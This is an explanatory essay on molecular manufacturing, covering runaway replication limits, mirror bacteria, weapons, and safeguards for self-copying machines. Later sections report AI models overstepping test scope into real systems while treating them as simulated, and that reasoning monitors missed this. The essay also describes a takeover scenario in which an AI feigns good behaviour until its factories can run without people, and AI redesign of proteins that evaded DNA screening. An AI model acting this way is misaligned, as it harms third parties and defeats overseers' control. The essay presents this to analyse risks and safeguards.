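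Machines small enough to travel through a water main could look for leaks without anyone digging up the street. They could also deliver repair material to fine cracks, as the capsules in self-healing concrete already do. In rubble, they might pick out asbestos fibres or separate old cement from gravel so that the material could be reused. Nobody has demonstrated this on the scale of a building site, and machines working in the open would have to cope with dirt and weather that a sealed factory keeps out.

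Small machines are bad at carrying things long distances. A machine one micron long that moved ten times its own length every second would need nearly four months to cross 100 metres, a distance a lorry covers in seconds.

Lifting takes little energy. Raising the whole 100-million-tonne city by ten metres would use about four minutes of the solar supply. Reaching the necessary height is harder. Enough small machines could push up a five-tonne beam, but to raise it 20 metres they would need something to stand on, and if they stacked themselves into a tower, they would in effect be a crane. Digging foundations and packing down soil also require large forces over large areas. A building site would probably still use ordinary heavy machinery, with small machines treating surfaces and checking joints.

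### Utility fog

The most ambitious proposal would eliminate most fixed buildings. In *Utility Fog*, Hall (1993) imagined filling houses and covering roads with tiny robots called foglets, which would link arms to form walls, furniture or vehicles and rearrange themselves on command. Each foglet would have a body 10 microns wide and 12 telescoping arms 50 microns long. The fog could behave like a solid, a liquid or air, depending on how the arms responded to a push. A house would need about a quadrillion foglets, and separate machines would have to make them because foglets could not copy themselves.

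Hall says that fog locked in place would withstand a pull of 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi), or about 7 megapascals. The foglets fill about 3 percent of the space, their arms can bear 100,000 psi, and in this kind of lattice roughly a third of the material resists a pull in any one direction:

0.03 × 1/3 × 100,000 = 1,000 psi

The claim is reasonable if the grip between two foglets is as strong as the arms, which would be hard to achieve with moving fingers. Hall's dimensions also suggest that the foglets would fill less than 2 percent of the space, which would lower the strength to roughly 500 psi.

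With a strength of 1,000 psi and a fifth of the density of water, the fog would be about as strong for its weight as ordinary structural steel, but a fog support would need about 36 times the cross-section of a steel one to carry the same load. That is fine for the walls of a house. Hall accepts that fog could not make a parachute, which has to be thin and strong, or replace hard metal tools or anything very hot.

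Hall's figure of 20 micrograms for a foglet's weight is certainly wrong, because it would make the fog denser than gold. The stated density implies about 0.2 micrograms.

The power claim is harder to accept. When layers of fog slide past one another under load, the power they handle is

power per unit of volume = stress × difference in speed between layers / distance between layers

In a conference paper, also called *Utility Fog*, Hall assumes that neighbouring layers 0.1 millimetres apart can differ in speed by 10 metres per second. At full load, this takes about 700 kilowatts of power per cubic centimetre. Hall agrees that the fog could not survive turning all of that into heat, and proposes that each arm recover energy when something pushes it, as an electric car does when braking. With losses of only about 10 parts per million, the fog would produce 7 watts of heat per cubic centimetre.

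Those losses come from molecular motor designs that exist only on paper. If the motors lost 5 percent of their energy, as good present-day motors do, the fog would produce 35 kilowatts of heat per cubic centimetre and melt in a fraction of a second. Hall calculates that fog carrying the Empire State Building would give off less than a watt per cubic centimetre, but even that would be a large total, because the building's base covers about 7,000 square metres. At half a watt per cubic centimetre, each metre of fog beneath the building would give off 3.5 gigawatts while the layers moved at full speed.

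Slow movement would need much less power, and a stationary wall does no mechanical work, but its computers would still use energy. Hall allows a few nanowatts for each foglet, or a few kilowatts per cubic metre, and says the computers would have to go into standby when the fog was not moving. If each of a million residents had 200 cubic metres of fog and each foglet used three nanowatts, the computers would draw 600 gigawatts, 15 times the solar supply in the city estimate. With 99 percent of them switched off, they would still draw 6 gigawatts.

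That much fog would weigh 40 million tonnes, less than half as much as the imaginary city. But at Phoenix's figure of 250 kilowatt-hours to make each kilogram, the same solar panels would need about 29 years to supply the energy.

Hall also describes a version for construction sites, in which robots about a foot across form a scaffold and pass beams and panels up a skyscraper hand over hand. Hall thought engineers could already build such robots in 1993, but at far too high a price. NASA's lattice-building robots are an early step toward this, but they handle light blocks rather than steel beams.

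## How dangerous runaway copying would be

Foglets could not copy themselves, and a nanofactory would stop when someone unplugged it. Runaway replication, popularly known as grey goo, would need a machine that can do without everything people supply in the designs described so far. It would have to do five things at once:

- make all of its own parts, with no deliveries of microchips or other "vitamin parts";
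- build with wild feedstock, such as leaves or soil, instead of purified molecules;
- collect enough energy in the open;
- travel to fresh supplies after using up those nearby;
- withstand weather, sunlight, microbes and people trying to destroy it.

Living things meet all five requirements, so the combination is possible, but no artificial machine has met even the first. Each requirement makes the others harder to meet, because a machine that can digest many materials needs more tools, and one with armour has more to copy.

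### How fast it could spread

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly self-replicating nanomachines could consume the living world. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Plants and animals would be the most likely target because they supply both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock has little of either. He puts the total mass of life at 5 × 10^15 kilograms, about 23 percent of it carbon, and assumes a machine of 70 million atoms that copies itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, the descendants of one machine could use up all that carbon in about two hours.

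The 100-second figure comes from Drexler's design, which exists only on paper, for an arm that places a million atoms a second. Two arms each working at 20 operations a second, the pace of the fastest ribosomes, would need about 20 days to place 70 million atoms one at a time.

Scarce materials would slow the machines further. Molecular machine designs contain up to 8 percent sulphur, but living things contain only about 0.2 percent, so a machine could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself while it gathered enough sulphur. Machines released in one place and carried by wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth, although an attacker could avoid this delay by releasing them in many places.

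Waste heat sets a stricter limit. Half of the machines would appear in the last doubling, and the Earth would have to radiate the heat from making them into space. The shortest time for that doubling is

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

Here E is the waste heat, R is the Earth's radius, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, and S is the heat the Earth already receives from the Sun. The constants ε and σ determine how much heat a surface radiates at a given temperature. The table gives Freitas's results for different amounts of waste heat per kilogram.

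| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C above normal | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C above normal | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| Boiling point of water | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas considers 100 megajoules the most realistic figure, because no known design comes near 0.1 and a machine that consumes many different materials is unlikely to be efficient. The paper's best-known estimate is therefore 20 months, with 4 °C of warming that climate monitoring would detect almost at once. Faster machines would run hotter, so people would notice them sooner.

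The 20-month estimate is probably too long. It assumes that the last doubling releases about 5 × 10^23 joules, but Freitas also calculates that burning every living thing on Earth would release only about 10^23 joules. Machines that feed on plants and animals can't release more energy than their food contains. If the last doubling released half of that smaller total, it would take about two months at the same temperature. Freitas estimates that heat limits growth for about twice as long as the last doubling takes, or about four months. The trade-off between speed and detection still holds, but defenders would have less time.

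The amount of warning depends on whether it is measured in damage or in hours. If the machines copied themselves every 100 seconds until they had warmed the Earth by 19 °C, heat would begin to slow them when they weighed 50 million tonnes, about 0.001 percent of the mass of all life. By then they would be impossible to miss, because they would be giving off nearly 3,000 times as much power as humanity uses. But one machine's descendants could reach that mass in less than two hours if they had spread widely enough to keep finding food. Most of the time to respond would come afterwards, as their numbers grew more slowly.

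Machines that copied themselves very slowly could avoid producing noticeable heat. They would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter each year to outpace regrowth. Freitas expects people to find them by sampling soil and water. Machines made from rock minerals and powered by sunlight would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of all life.

Freitas's most alarming case is "gray dust", solar-powered machines that float in the air and build copies of themselves from its gases. Each would be about half a micrometre wide, including a graphite shield against ultraviolet light. Starting from one machine, the dust would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and could shade the whole Earth about 3.5 hours later. The machines could multiply this fast because together they would weigh less than a gram per square metre of ground.

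Even here, Freitas's formula for solar power implies a longer warning. It gives a copying time of one to four hours, depending on the strength of the sunlight, so the dust would take 5 to 19 hours of daylight to go from 1 percent to full coverage. Air monitors that count particles might detect it much earlier. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer Hal Finney also doubted that anyone could build a replicator from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, since most designs need other elements.

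Anyone can check the arithmetic behind these times, but it relies on assumptions about the machines' size, speed and efficiency. The calculations are most useful for setting limits. They show that machines that waste as much energy as Freitas expects could not consume the biosphere in an afternoon, however fast each one could copy itself.

### Accident or intention

Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that useful manufacturing does not require a free-living replicator. A nanofactory can stay in one place, run on outside power and prepared feedstock, and still make another nanofactory. The ability to forage or survive outdoors would add nothing to its output and would be very hard to engineer. They concluded that a runaway replicator was unlikely to arise unless somebody built one on purpose. Open Philanthropy reports that Phoenix thinks someone will probably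 try eventually.

Freitas agrees that an accident is very unlikely, but makes an exception for experiments meant to create general-purpose artificial life, perhaps with software that evolves designs by trial and selection.

This judgement about what engineers would want to build is convincing for factories, but less convincing for machines that work outdoors. A machine that looked for leaks in water mains or sorted rubble would need to move, tolerate dirt and perhaps collect its own energy. If its designers also let it build with the rubble, it would have four of the five abilities and lack only the ability to make all its own parts. A series of useful improvements could therefore bring a machine close to runaway copying without anyone intending it.

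### Mirror bacteria

The nearest present concern is a living replicator called a mirror bacterium. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but if it worked as well as an ordinary bacterium, it could copy itself without a factory and might survive in the wild.

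In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that nobody should make mirror bacteria. They included two Nobel laureates, several researchers who had hoped to create such bacteria themselves, and Kate Adamala, whose group later built SpudCell. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) expect two kinds of natural defence to fail.

First, mirror bacteria might evade immune systems, which recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. To make antibodies, the body usually has to cut a foreign protein into pieces and show them to immune cells. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Other animals and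 plants seem to have similar weaknesses, although researchers know less about their immune systems. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect an unusually wide range of species.

The second defence is predation. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them. This matters because a population grows only if its members divide faster than they die, and in the sea off California, bacteria died or were eaten about as fast as they divided.

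A mirror strain could spread even if it divided slowly, as long as its cells died more slowly still. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary bacteria divide once a day and die equally fast, so their numbers stay the same. A mirror strain that found less food might divide only once every four days. But if deaths alone would halve its numbers every ten days, it would still double about once a week. Mirror bacteria could not use many ordinary nutrients, though they could use some that have no left- or right-handed form. Nobody knows how much this would slow their growth.

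The evidence is indirect, since researchers have tested mirror molecules but never a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues describe their analysis as "necessarily uncertain" and say that most of them were sceptical at first. They cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they don't estimate how likely such infections are. They also doubt that built-in safeguards would be enough, because these could fail through evolution or human error, or someone could remove them. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but not whole ecosystems.

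Estimates of when somebody could make a mirror bacterium are also judgements. The 2024 warning put it at least a decade away. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports a range of 10 to 30 years and says that no group is known to be trying, though governments funded mirror-life projects as recently as 2019. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, warn that few reliable signs would show it was getting close. Freitas's heat alarm would not help either, because bacteria that took hours or days to double would release little extra heat. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, says that better tests may be possible.

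Since the warning, scientists have argued more about how much other research to restrict than about whether to make mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they could be used in long-lasting drugs. Adamala and colleagues would allow most work on them but restrict work on some that are key components of a cell. Two people who helped write the warning acknowledged in Think Global Health in 2025 that it was still unclear where to draw the line. Gérard Escher, an adviser quoted in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), prefers a few narrow prohibitions to sweeping global rules, and thinks governance is especially timely when public accounts go further than the science.

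So far the response has mostly been voluntary. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit. A brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, posted by the United Nations University, rates the risk from mirror molecules as low but the risk from self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

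Writers in Think Global Health said in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Kalra and colleagues, however, write that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, and that others might pursue it because they reject the warnings or think they could control it as a weapon. They recommend that the United States promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects a rival of doing so, and work openly with China and other scientific powers to prevent it. They want agreements in place before the first organism exists, because it might be impossible to contain.

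Freitas and Merkle oppose a ban on molecular nanotechnology research, arguing that it would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups working on defences. Their argument depends on defences being possible and on the research being valuable enough that someone would continue it. Adamala and colleagues doubt both conditions in the case of mirror bacteria, because countermeasures could not protect the whole environment and there are other ways to make the useful molecules.

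### Weapons and concentrated power

Drexler and Phoenix consider other dangers of molecular manufacturing more likely than grey goo and expect them to arrive first. Weapons are the most obvious of these dangers. According to Open Philanthropy, a nanofactory could use common materials to make weapons cheaply and in large numbers, and could make more nanofactories to increase capacity. Designers could also build and test a new weapon on the same site. Open Philanthropy guesses that the most worrying products would include novel drones, and uranium centrifuges far simpler to build than today's.

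Small groups could then produce weapons that now require a large industry. States might race to build up their arsenals, and Phoenix suggested that one state might use force to stop another from getting advanced factories.

Fast doubling would make such a race unstable. Suppose two countries have factories that double every week, and one country starts eight weeks earlier. That country will have 256 times the other's capacity as long as both keep growing at that rate. With Binder's doubling time of ten and a half months, the same head start would give it only about 13 percent more capacity. A government that expected weekly doubling would have a strong reason to start first and little time to negotiate.

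Umbrello and Baum's *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) argues that people may exaggerate the danger of an arms race. They count ten countries out of roughly 200 that have built nuclear weapons, and only two that entered an open-ended race. They expect most governments to want cheap, precise weapons that cause less unintended destruction. If such weapons could replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent, molecular manufacturing might make disarmament easier.

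The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring. Nuclear weapons have always needed scarce materials and expensive plants, and a nanofactory that made better centrifuges would lower that barrier. Umbrello and Baum acknowledge that precise weapons could also make war more common, because leaders would be more willing to use them. They worry more about small violent groups than about an arms race, although better sensors might help governments find hidden arsenals.

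The same sensors could help a government control its own citizens. Umbrello and Baum describe a scenario in which a state makes millions of tiny devices to spy on other countries and later uses them at home. In the worst case, an oppressive world government would have no rival able to remove it. Such a government would be less likely if many countries had the technology, but then more groups would also have access to the weapons. Citizens could also use cheap cameras to record abuses by officials, so Umbrello and Baum could not decide whether surveillance would be good or bad overall.

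In their final assessment, they weigh the effects of molecular manufacturing on wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI and space travel, but leave out grey goo as too unlikely to matter in comparison. They lean towards a net benefit, mainly because cheap solar power and machines that remove carbon dioxide could limit climate change. But they don't quantify any of the effects, and they acknowledge that the result could be negative if the danger from small groups or AI proved large. Open Philanthropy's review also consists mostly of judgements.

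Somewhat reassuringly, the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that a sudden jump in dangerous abilities would be extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless it came from a secret government programme. Advanced AI could make this less reassuring by compressing years of visible progress into months.

### An AI that no longer needs people

A hostile AI would have a practical reason to keep people alive if it relied on them to run its power stations and make its chips. The online essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that self-replicating technology would remove that reason. It predicts that an AI indifferent to people would replace their industry with nanomachines, kill them and use the world's materials for itself.

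Umbrello and Baum write that molecular manufacturing could also produce much faster computers, which might let an AI improve itself so quickly that people had little time to train it to behave well. For this reason, some AI researchers would prefer advanced AI to arrive before molecular manufacturing.

The usual reply to the takeover scenario is that nobody can invent nanotechnology by thought alone. The recent experiments that placed carbon atoms on silicon support this general point, since calculations alone could have led a designer to reject a tool that worked. Freitas and Merkle coauthored those experiments, so one commenter on the essay is out of date in arguing that their long effort to build with diamond struggled and eventually petered out. Another commenter doubts that the first superhuman AIs could design nanotechnology until they had much more computing hardware, which could take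 years to build.

According to the essay, an AI would not need nanotechnology to replace people. Ordinary robot factories that could copy themselves without human help would be enough, and nothing in physics forbids them. The essay cites Carl Feynman's estimate that they could double in about five weeks. At that rate, a 100-tonne factory could grow to 100 million tonnes in less than two years.

A commenter guesses that a machine shop would need about five years to reproduce its own equipment, about 50 times as long as Feynman's estimate. The guess leaves out electronics, the hardest steels and perhaps bearings. Both figures are rough and describe machines nobody has built. Binder's estimate of ten and a half months falls between them and is better supported because it draws on data from real industries. But it describes a whole economy and assumes that robots and AI can already do all the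 work.

Laboratory work on nanotechnology would not be a reliable protection, as the counter-reply argues. But an AI using ordinary factories would still depend on human suppliers until it reached full closure, meaning that it could make everything it needed, including its own chips. Chips are among the last things that any self-copying system becomes able to make.

Mines, power stations and chip plants would also be hard to hide, though the essay suggests an AI could make the first few factories secretly. One commenter thinks an AI would more likely build them with people's enthusiastic help, by behaving well, advising governments and persuading investors to pay for robot factories. People would discover its real aims only once the factories could run without them. In that case, the slower route would give people more time and perhaps two or three chances to correct the AI, but only if they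 could tell something was wrong.

Another commenter suggests that early AIs might resist the development of more powerful ones, because a superintelligence could threaten them as well as people. This is a guess about the AIs' motives, and calculating how fast factories can double would not test it.

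## Safeguards and rules for machines that copy themselves

Runaway copying would require a machine that needs nothing from people, so most proposed safeguards make the machine depend on something people supply, such as a factory around it, a rare ingredient or a signal. Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if it cannot survive mutation or evolve, and does not compete with living things for resources or feed on them. The term is too strong because every safeguard they list can fail, though some are much harder to defeat than others.

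### Keeping the machines in a factory

The simplest safeguard is to build machines that cannot function on their own. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery to copy itself and the instructions for doing so. By contrast, Jacobstein writes, a machine removed from a nanofactory would be as inert as a light bulb taken from its socket.

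Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler compares this kind of machinery to a blacksmith's tools. A blacksmith can use the tools to make a second set, but they never multiply on their own. For safe use, Drexler requires that every system lack some function it would need to copy itself without help.

A fixed factory can still make dangerous products. Drexler suggested to Open Philanthropy that designers could limit a factory to a range of products that excludes weapons. The limit would also have to exclude unrestricted factories. Otherwise, an owner who bypassed the software once could make an unrestricted factory, and all of its copies could be unrestricted too.

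Machines that work outdoors or inside the body could come from a factory and be unable to copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle recommend this for medical devices, which would be simpler, smaller and more efficient without copying equipment. The same reasoning applies to a machine that looks for leaks in a water main, since it doesn't need to reproduce to do its job.

### Rationing an essential ingredient

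Machines that do copy themselves outside a factory could depend on an artificial "vitamin" that nature does not supply. If the vitamin makes up a share v of each machine's mass, then m kilograms of it are enough for at most

M = m / v

kilograms of machines. If v is 0.1 percent, a kilogram of the vitamin allows a tonne of machines, however fast they copy. Stopping deliveries would end the copying but leave existing machines working.

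Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, apply this idea to self-replicating machines for the Moon. The machines would need sodium and chlorine from Earth, because both are scarce in lunar soil, and tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a central supply at the lunar south pole. Withholding either group would prevent them from making motor magnets and other parts. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that central supply points would become bottlenecks as the population grew, and that withholding sodium and chlorine would not work as a safeguard on Mars. It would also fail near an ocean on Earth, because seawater contains both elements.

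The safeguard fails if the ingredient is available somewhere else or if someone learns to make it. The assembler that Freitas and Merkle prefer would build with simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, so it could not use a forest as raw material. But butane occurs in natural gas, and people store it in large tanks. An artificial compound with no other use would be safer.

### How often engineered microbes escape

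Biologists have measured how well this kind of dependence works in bacteria. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has recommended that no more than one engineered cell in 100 million should escape its safeguards. Dependence on an ordinary nutrient is weak protection, because a bacterium that cannot make the nutrient may find it in soil or dead cells.

In 2015, George Church's group at Harvard and Farren Isaacs's group at Yale made *E. coli* depend on amino acids that do not occur in nature. They altered essential proteins so that the cell could not make working versions without one of these amino acids. The best strains needed it in several proteins, and neither group found any cells of those strains that could grow without it. Isaacs's group also combined several weaker safeguards, including essential genes that worked only when a particular chemical was supplied.

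A kilogram of bacteria contains about 10^15 cells, so even these rates allow some escapes in a large population.

| Safeguard in *E. coli* | Escape rate | Possible escapes per kilogram of cells |
|---|---|---|
| NIH limit | 1 in 100 million | 10 million |
| Artificial amino acid, Yale | None found among 100 billion cells | Up to roughly 10,000 |
| Artificial amino acid, Harvard | Below about 1 in 450 billion | Up to roughly 2,200 |
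| Several weaker safeguards together, Yale | Below about 1 in 770 billion | Up to roughly 1,300 |

The last three rates are the experiments' detection limits, so the true rates may be much lower. They also come from laboratory cultures, where cells could not pick up genes from the huge variety of microbes in soil.

Combined safeguards work best when they fail independently. If one cell in a million can escape each of two independent safeguards, only one in a trillion should escape both. But a single mutation can sometimes defeat several safeguards at once. In the Yale bacteria, one altered tRNA could insert an ordinary amino acid everywhere the artificial one was supposed to be required, and the group had to block that route.

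Results in crops have been weaker. Freitas and Merkle report that genetic barriers meant to stop modified plants from spreading their genes had "only limited success".

Machines might be easier to contain than microbes, because their parts cannot mutate to make a missing ingredient. But a design mistake would be present in every copy, whereas a mutation starts in one cell. The bacterial rates are therefore evidence that layered dependence can work, but not estimates for machines.

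### Instructions from outside

Merkle's preferred safeguard is the broadcast architecture, in which no machine holds the full design. A central computer stores the plan and sends it out one step at a time, perhaps as pressure waves in the fluid around the machines. Each machine can interpret only simple commands, such as moving its arm one nanometre to the left, so it cannot work alone. According to Freitas and Merkle, this architecture also makes the machines smaller and lets an operator switch them to a new product quickly.

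Ribosomes depend on messenger RNA in much the same way. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment in which a molecule that blocked one kind of messenger RNA cut production of its protein by 98 percent. They also cite a televised robot-fighting contest whose rules require a robot's motors and weapons to lose power within one second of losing the control signal, a rule that a molecular machine could also follow.

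The company Zyvex proposed an assembly system that combines broadcast control with rationed parts. Tiny robotic arms would assemble more arms, but Freitas and Merkle explain that the arms would need control signals and power from outside, as well as parts made with chip-manufacturing methods.

Someone could record the broadcast, however, and replay it to stolen machines elsewhere, as thieves have done with the codes that open garage doors. The machines could require a new code with every message, but checking it would take memory and computing power that the broadcast design was meant to avoid.

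City-scale construction would need local control, which conflicts with relying on a central signal for safety. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that local control is more adaptable and works better for large groups, but they think central control is probably safer. The more each machine can decide and remember for itself, the less effective losing the signal is as a safeguard.

### Counters

Many human cells can divide only about 50 times because the protective caps on their chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter with each division. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) proposes a mechanical version of this limit. Each machine has a row of blank memory cells and physically removes one before it makes copies, which inherit the shortened row.

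If every machine makes r copies in each generation and keeps working, the population after i generations is

P = (1 + r)^i

With two copies per generation and 13 memory cells, the population stops growing at about 1.6 million. The parent must also shorten its own row of cells, or it could keep making copies forever.

The weak point is a second counter that limits each machine to two copies per generation. If it sticks, the machine can keep making copies without using up more of the row. If each machine made ten copies per generation instead of two, 13 generations would produce about 34 trillion machines. Freitas and Merkle likewise warn that designers must limit the number of offspring as well as the number of generations.

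Ellery compares the failure of a machine's copy counter to cancer. Between 85 and 90 percent of human tumours make an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, which lets their cells keep dividing. Faults are likely to occur in large populations of machines. Making 1.6 million machines takes nearly 1.6 million acts of copying. If a permanent fault disabled the counter once in every million copies, the chance of at least one runaway family would be about 80 percent.

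Ellery therefore adds another safeguard, a stored computer virus that ruins a machine's control circuits when the machine starts a third copy. Machines controlled by broadcast could do without a counter, because an operator could order them to disable themselves.

### Locked designs

A machine that carries its own plan could evolve if a copying error left the plan slightly different but still usable. To prevent this, the Foresight guidelines recommend encrypting the plan so that changing one digit turns the decrypted version into nonsense and the machine cannot build anything. A check value can have the same effect if the machine stops whenever the value is wrong.

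Neither method detects a fault in the machinery. Freitas and Merkle quote Yudkowsky's question about an error that works like a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. A defective lever arm might still work but cause the same defect in every arm it helped to build, so the defect could spread like a mutation.

Encryption is also weak against a thief, because a machine that can read an encrypted plan must contain the key. Digital signatures would be better. The designer keeps a secret key for approving plans, while each machine holds a public key that can check an approval but cannot create one. A thief would then have to rebuild the part of the machine that checks approvals. Signatures offer no protection if whoever holds the secret key approves a dangerous plan.

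### When an AI is the controller

Broadcast instructions, signed plans and shutdown commands all rely on the controller. If an AI runs the factory, the same system might choose the plan, approve it, send the instructions and order the feedstock. Adding safeguards then helps much less than the bacterial experiments suggest. Suppose that n safeguards each fail independently with probability p, and that a faulty controller, which has probability c, defeats all of them. The chance of total failure is

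P = c + (1 − c) × p^n

Three safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times would all fail together once in a billion times if their failures were independent. If one controller runs all three and goes wrong once in 100 times, the risk that all three fail is about one in 100, and a fourth safeguard under its control would barely reduce it.

Recent tests show how an AI controller could go wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models got into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security tests in which a model had to retrieve a piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

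Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After further study, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they were reckless about possible harm. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but carried on in most reruns.

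The models did not try to hide what they had done, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task. The company has since reported some improvement. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

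These incidents matter for physical machines because engineers would probably train and test a factory's controller in simulation, and a controller that mistook the real factory for another test might send commands it would otherwise withhold. Telling the controller that it has no connection to real equipment does not prevent this if the connection exists. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the four incidents. The equivalent in a factory would be a feedstock valve and a power switch that the AI cannot operate.

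In a factory, a separate system should check the controller's commands and the flow of materials, whatever explanation the controller gives. Anthropic found that monitors designed to read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

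The incidents are much weaker evidence that an AI would try to take over a factory. Testers had asked the models to attack a computer and had removed the safeguards that protect released versions. The incidents also don't make self-replicating machines easier to build. Unlike software, which can spread through a network in seconds, a machine needs material and energy for every copy. Closing a valve can stop it without its controller's cooperation, although the controller might persuade a person to reopen the valve.

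Better training could make the controller safer, but it is hard to show that the training has worked. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic estimates that the expected harm from its models' known misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend, is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An AI that could design and run a molecular factory would be much more capable, so limited ability would offer little reassurance about its safety.

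### Voluntary rules and their precedents

The most detailed rules for self-replicating nanotechnology are the Foresight guidelines, which began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Drexler, Merkle and Jacobstein were among the participants. The guidelines rule out replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment and discourage evolution in manufacturing systems. They also call for records that would let investigators trace any replicating system.

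The guidelines are voluntary. In the 2006 version, researchers, companies and governments score themselves from 0 to 5 on how well they comply. Jacobstein suggests that later versions could use laboratory certificates, random inspections and insurance requirements. He also acknowledges that openly discussing long-term risks and regulation made the guidelines harder to accept. In 2000, Zyvex became the first company to support them, but nobody has yet built a machine that would test whether they prevent accidents.

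Their model was the NIH's rules for recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone some of these experiments, and the NIH issued guidelines two years later. Jacobstein notes that privately funded researchers voluntarily kept submitting their plans for review. The NIH gradually relaxed the rules as experience grew. This precedent is encouraging, but it involved a fairly small profession that depended heavily on public funding, whereas cheap nanofactories could have millions of owners.

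DNA-synthesis screening is a closer precedent for safeguards on a factory that builds from files. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Similar checks could stop a nanofactory from making forbidden products.

In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software used to screen DNA orders failed to recognise many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. A nanofactory's filter would face the same problem, because an AI could change a forbidden design or divide it into harmless-looking parts. Customers can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, which moves the check from a company to the machine's owner. With a desktop nanofactory, the owner would control the check from the start.

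### Existing law

As of December 2026, there appears to be no AI or nanotechnology law written specifically for physical machines that copy themselves. The introductory text of the European Union's AI Act lists related risks from powerful general-purpose models, including the ability to control physical systems and the possibility of models "making copies of themselves", but those copies are software. The Act could apply to an AI model that ran a molecular factory, while the factory would come under ordinary laws on product safety, chemicals and pollution.

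In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines needed standards or guidelines. The final law kept the study of self-replicating machines, although Freitas and Merkle write that it asked only for a study of molecular self-assembly. The two studies are in different parts of the same section. The law required experts to examine the question, but it set no rules for anyone building such machines.

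Freitas and Merkle want countries to prohibit replicators that are not inherently safe, with penalties under national and international law. They also expect medical regulators to refuse any non-biological device that could copy itself inside a patient. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) describes stricter proposals. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued that people should not develop this kind of technology at all, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama called for a moratorium.

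Jacobstein warns that existing arms-control treaties might not cover weapons based on molecular nanotechnology. He thinks a treaty could add particular weapons but should not treat the whole technology as a weapon, because it is more like chemistry than chemical weapons.

### Verification, secrecy and the cost of caution

A ban is only useful if someone can detect violations. Inspectors can look for nuclear weapons programmes partly by tracking uranium and plutonium, but a molecular factory would build mainly with carbon, which is everywhere. Jacobstein argues that a 99.99 percent effective ban could leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. He points out that the treaty banning biological weapons was massively violated from the start.

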